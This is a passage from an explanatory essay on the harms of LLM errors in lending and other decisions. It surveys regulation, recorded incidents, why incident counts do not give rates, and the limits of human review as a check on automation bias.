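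The rules on how American banks manage their models are looser. According to the OCC, the April 2026 guidance that excludes generative AI sets no enforceable standards for the models it does cover, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they have withdrawn older instructions for examining credit scoring models. They also planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI, which could lead to rules later.

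The exclusion doesn't cancel a bank's other duties. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left generative AI out because it is changing too fast for fixed rules, and that the laws on what banks do with its output still apply. A bank could also keep using checks designed under the old guidance, such as those from Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo, which include fairness testing and explainability. They also warned that generated text can describe a trend correctly but get the financial figures badly wrong. An error of that kind could halve a person's stated income.

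The European Union's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness, recruiting workers and sorting emergency patients among its high-risk uses. Companies in these areas will have to manage risks, keep logs, test for accuracy and let people oversee the system. The Act's rules on training data also cover labelling, so they can apply to an LLM that marked old loans as "defaulted", even if it never processed the applicant's file.

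None of these duties applies to a bank's loan system yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, applicants in the EU have to rely on other laws, including data protection rules that restrict decisions made entirely by computers.

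### Recorded cases

Published cases range from false statements that a generative model certainly wrote to deaths in which the model's role is unknown. None of the cases described here involves a loan refusal, perhaps only because refused applicants rarely learn enough to complain.

Harm is easiest to trace to the model when the generated text is itself the mistake. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's phone software, which used a language model to summarise news alerts, had displayed a summary saying that a man charged with murder had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. After more false summaries, Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025. Nobody disputes that the software generated the false text. It misinformed readers and harmed the BBC's reputation, but no physical or financial injury is on record.

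In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of a tool that used an LLM to find contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool certainly made errors, but it is unclear whether they harmed anyone. The tool gave the LLM only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The LLM valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them.

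Those cancellations included maintenance for a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. But the department said its staff reviewed the contracts, so it might have cancelled some of them without the tool. ProPublica didn't link the cancellations to an injury to any particular veteran. The engineer who wrote the tool said that nobody should simply run it and act on its output.

A third case is still in court. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The judge did not rule on whether the claims are true. The claims concern algorithmic screening in general, so even a win for the applicants wouldn't necessarily show that an LLM was at fault.

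The most serious case, and one of the most disputed, is a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, based on US officials, that blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The US military was using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

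The deaths are certain, but the public evidence doesn't show whether Claude processed anything about the school. If the system's records were years out of date, an accurate summary of them would have been just as deadly as an invented one. The case is a strong reason to demand the logs, but weak evidence about how often LLMs cause harm. In the Binance theft, the loss is also clear, but the AI tool's contribution isn't. For medical transcripts, researchers measured the invented text but not what happened to patients.

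### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Counting such cases can't show how dangerous generative components are. A rate needs the number of harmful decisions divided by the number of all decisions, and companies rarely publish either. A public list of incidents contains only the cases that got through several filters:

recorded cases = decisions × share that cause harm × share noticed × share traced to the model × share reported

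Suppose lenders make a million decisions with the help of LLMs and wrongly harm 10,000 applicants (1%). If 2% of those applicants notice, 5% of those who notice can trace the mistake to an LLM, and journalists report 10% of the traced cases, a public list of incidents will contain one case. Now suppose a phone company generates a million news summaries and 100 (0.01%) are harmful. If people notice half of them, can easily trace all of those to an LLM, and journalists report 10% of the traced cases, the list will contain five cases. The phone software would have five times as many recorded incidents as the lenders, although its rate of harm is a hundred times lower.

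A growing incident count is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect worse models, more use of the same models, or more journalists looking for stories. Incidents also vary in how many people they affect. One faulty labelling run that led a bank to refuse 3,000 people might count as a single incident.

A bank could estimate its own error rate by taking a random sample of decisions, including approvals, and having people check them against the original documents. Unlike a list of complaints, the sample would include people who never realised anything had gone wrong.

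### Does a human in the loop prevent harm?

Organisations often answer these concerns by saying that a person makes the final decision. Veterans Affairs staff reviewed the flagged contracts, and Amodei has said that a human makes the final decision on military strikes. Experiments suggest that having a person decide is much weaker protection than it sounds.

People make biased decisions even without AI. In research reviewed in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters preferred candidates with male names and sent 4% to 19% fewer messages to people from immigrant and minority backgrounds. The review also notes that biased LLM recommendations can alter and limit human decisions.

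In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for various jobs, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, participants followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The participants had no career at stake, so professional recruiters might resist more.

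Experts also follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. The suggestions were grades, not generated text, but Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with an LLM. Doctors who had completed a course on AI scored 73% on diagnosis when the LLM's advice contained deliberate errors, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

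People can also reject good advice, as some doctors did in Wu and colleagues' study, so a reviewer with the final say can add errors as well as remove them.

Suppose an LLM recommends the wrong verdict on a share *e* of applications. A loan officer overrides a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *o* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o

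If an LLM makes recommendations on 10,000 applications with an error rate of 2%, 200 of them are wrong. An officer who follows bad advice 80% of the time corrects 40 of these. If the same officer also overrides just 1% of the 9,800 correct recommendations, that creates 98 new errors, and the bank would have made fewer mistakes without the review. For the review to reduce total errors at this error rate, the officer must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and this threshold rises as the LLM becomes more accurate.

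The bank can make overrides more likely to be correct by choosing which cases people review. If a program compares recorded incomes with bank statements and sends the officer only the cases where they conflict, perhaps 30% of those cases will contain an error. For overrides to fix more errors than they introduce, the officer then needs to be only a little over twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and can use the bank statement to tell them apart.

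Having officers write down their own view before they see the LLM's recommendation may also help, since they can't agree with a recommendation they haven't read. The bank can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting a few wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

A loan officer still can't see mistakes made before the application arrived. If an LLM mislabelled payment breaks years ago, the officer sees only a high default probability from a classifier that has passed its tests. To override that score, the officer would have to distrust a system that is usually right, for a reason that appears nowhere in the file.

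Applicants are often the best people to spot mistakes about their own circumstances. Someone who earns £3,000 a month and reads in a refusal letter that the bank recorded £1,500 will see the error at once. The bank then needs a person with the time and authority to check the payslip and reverse the decision.
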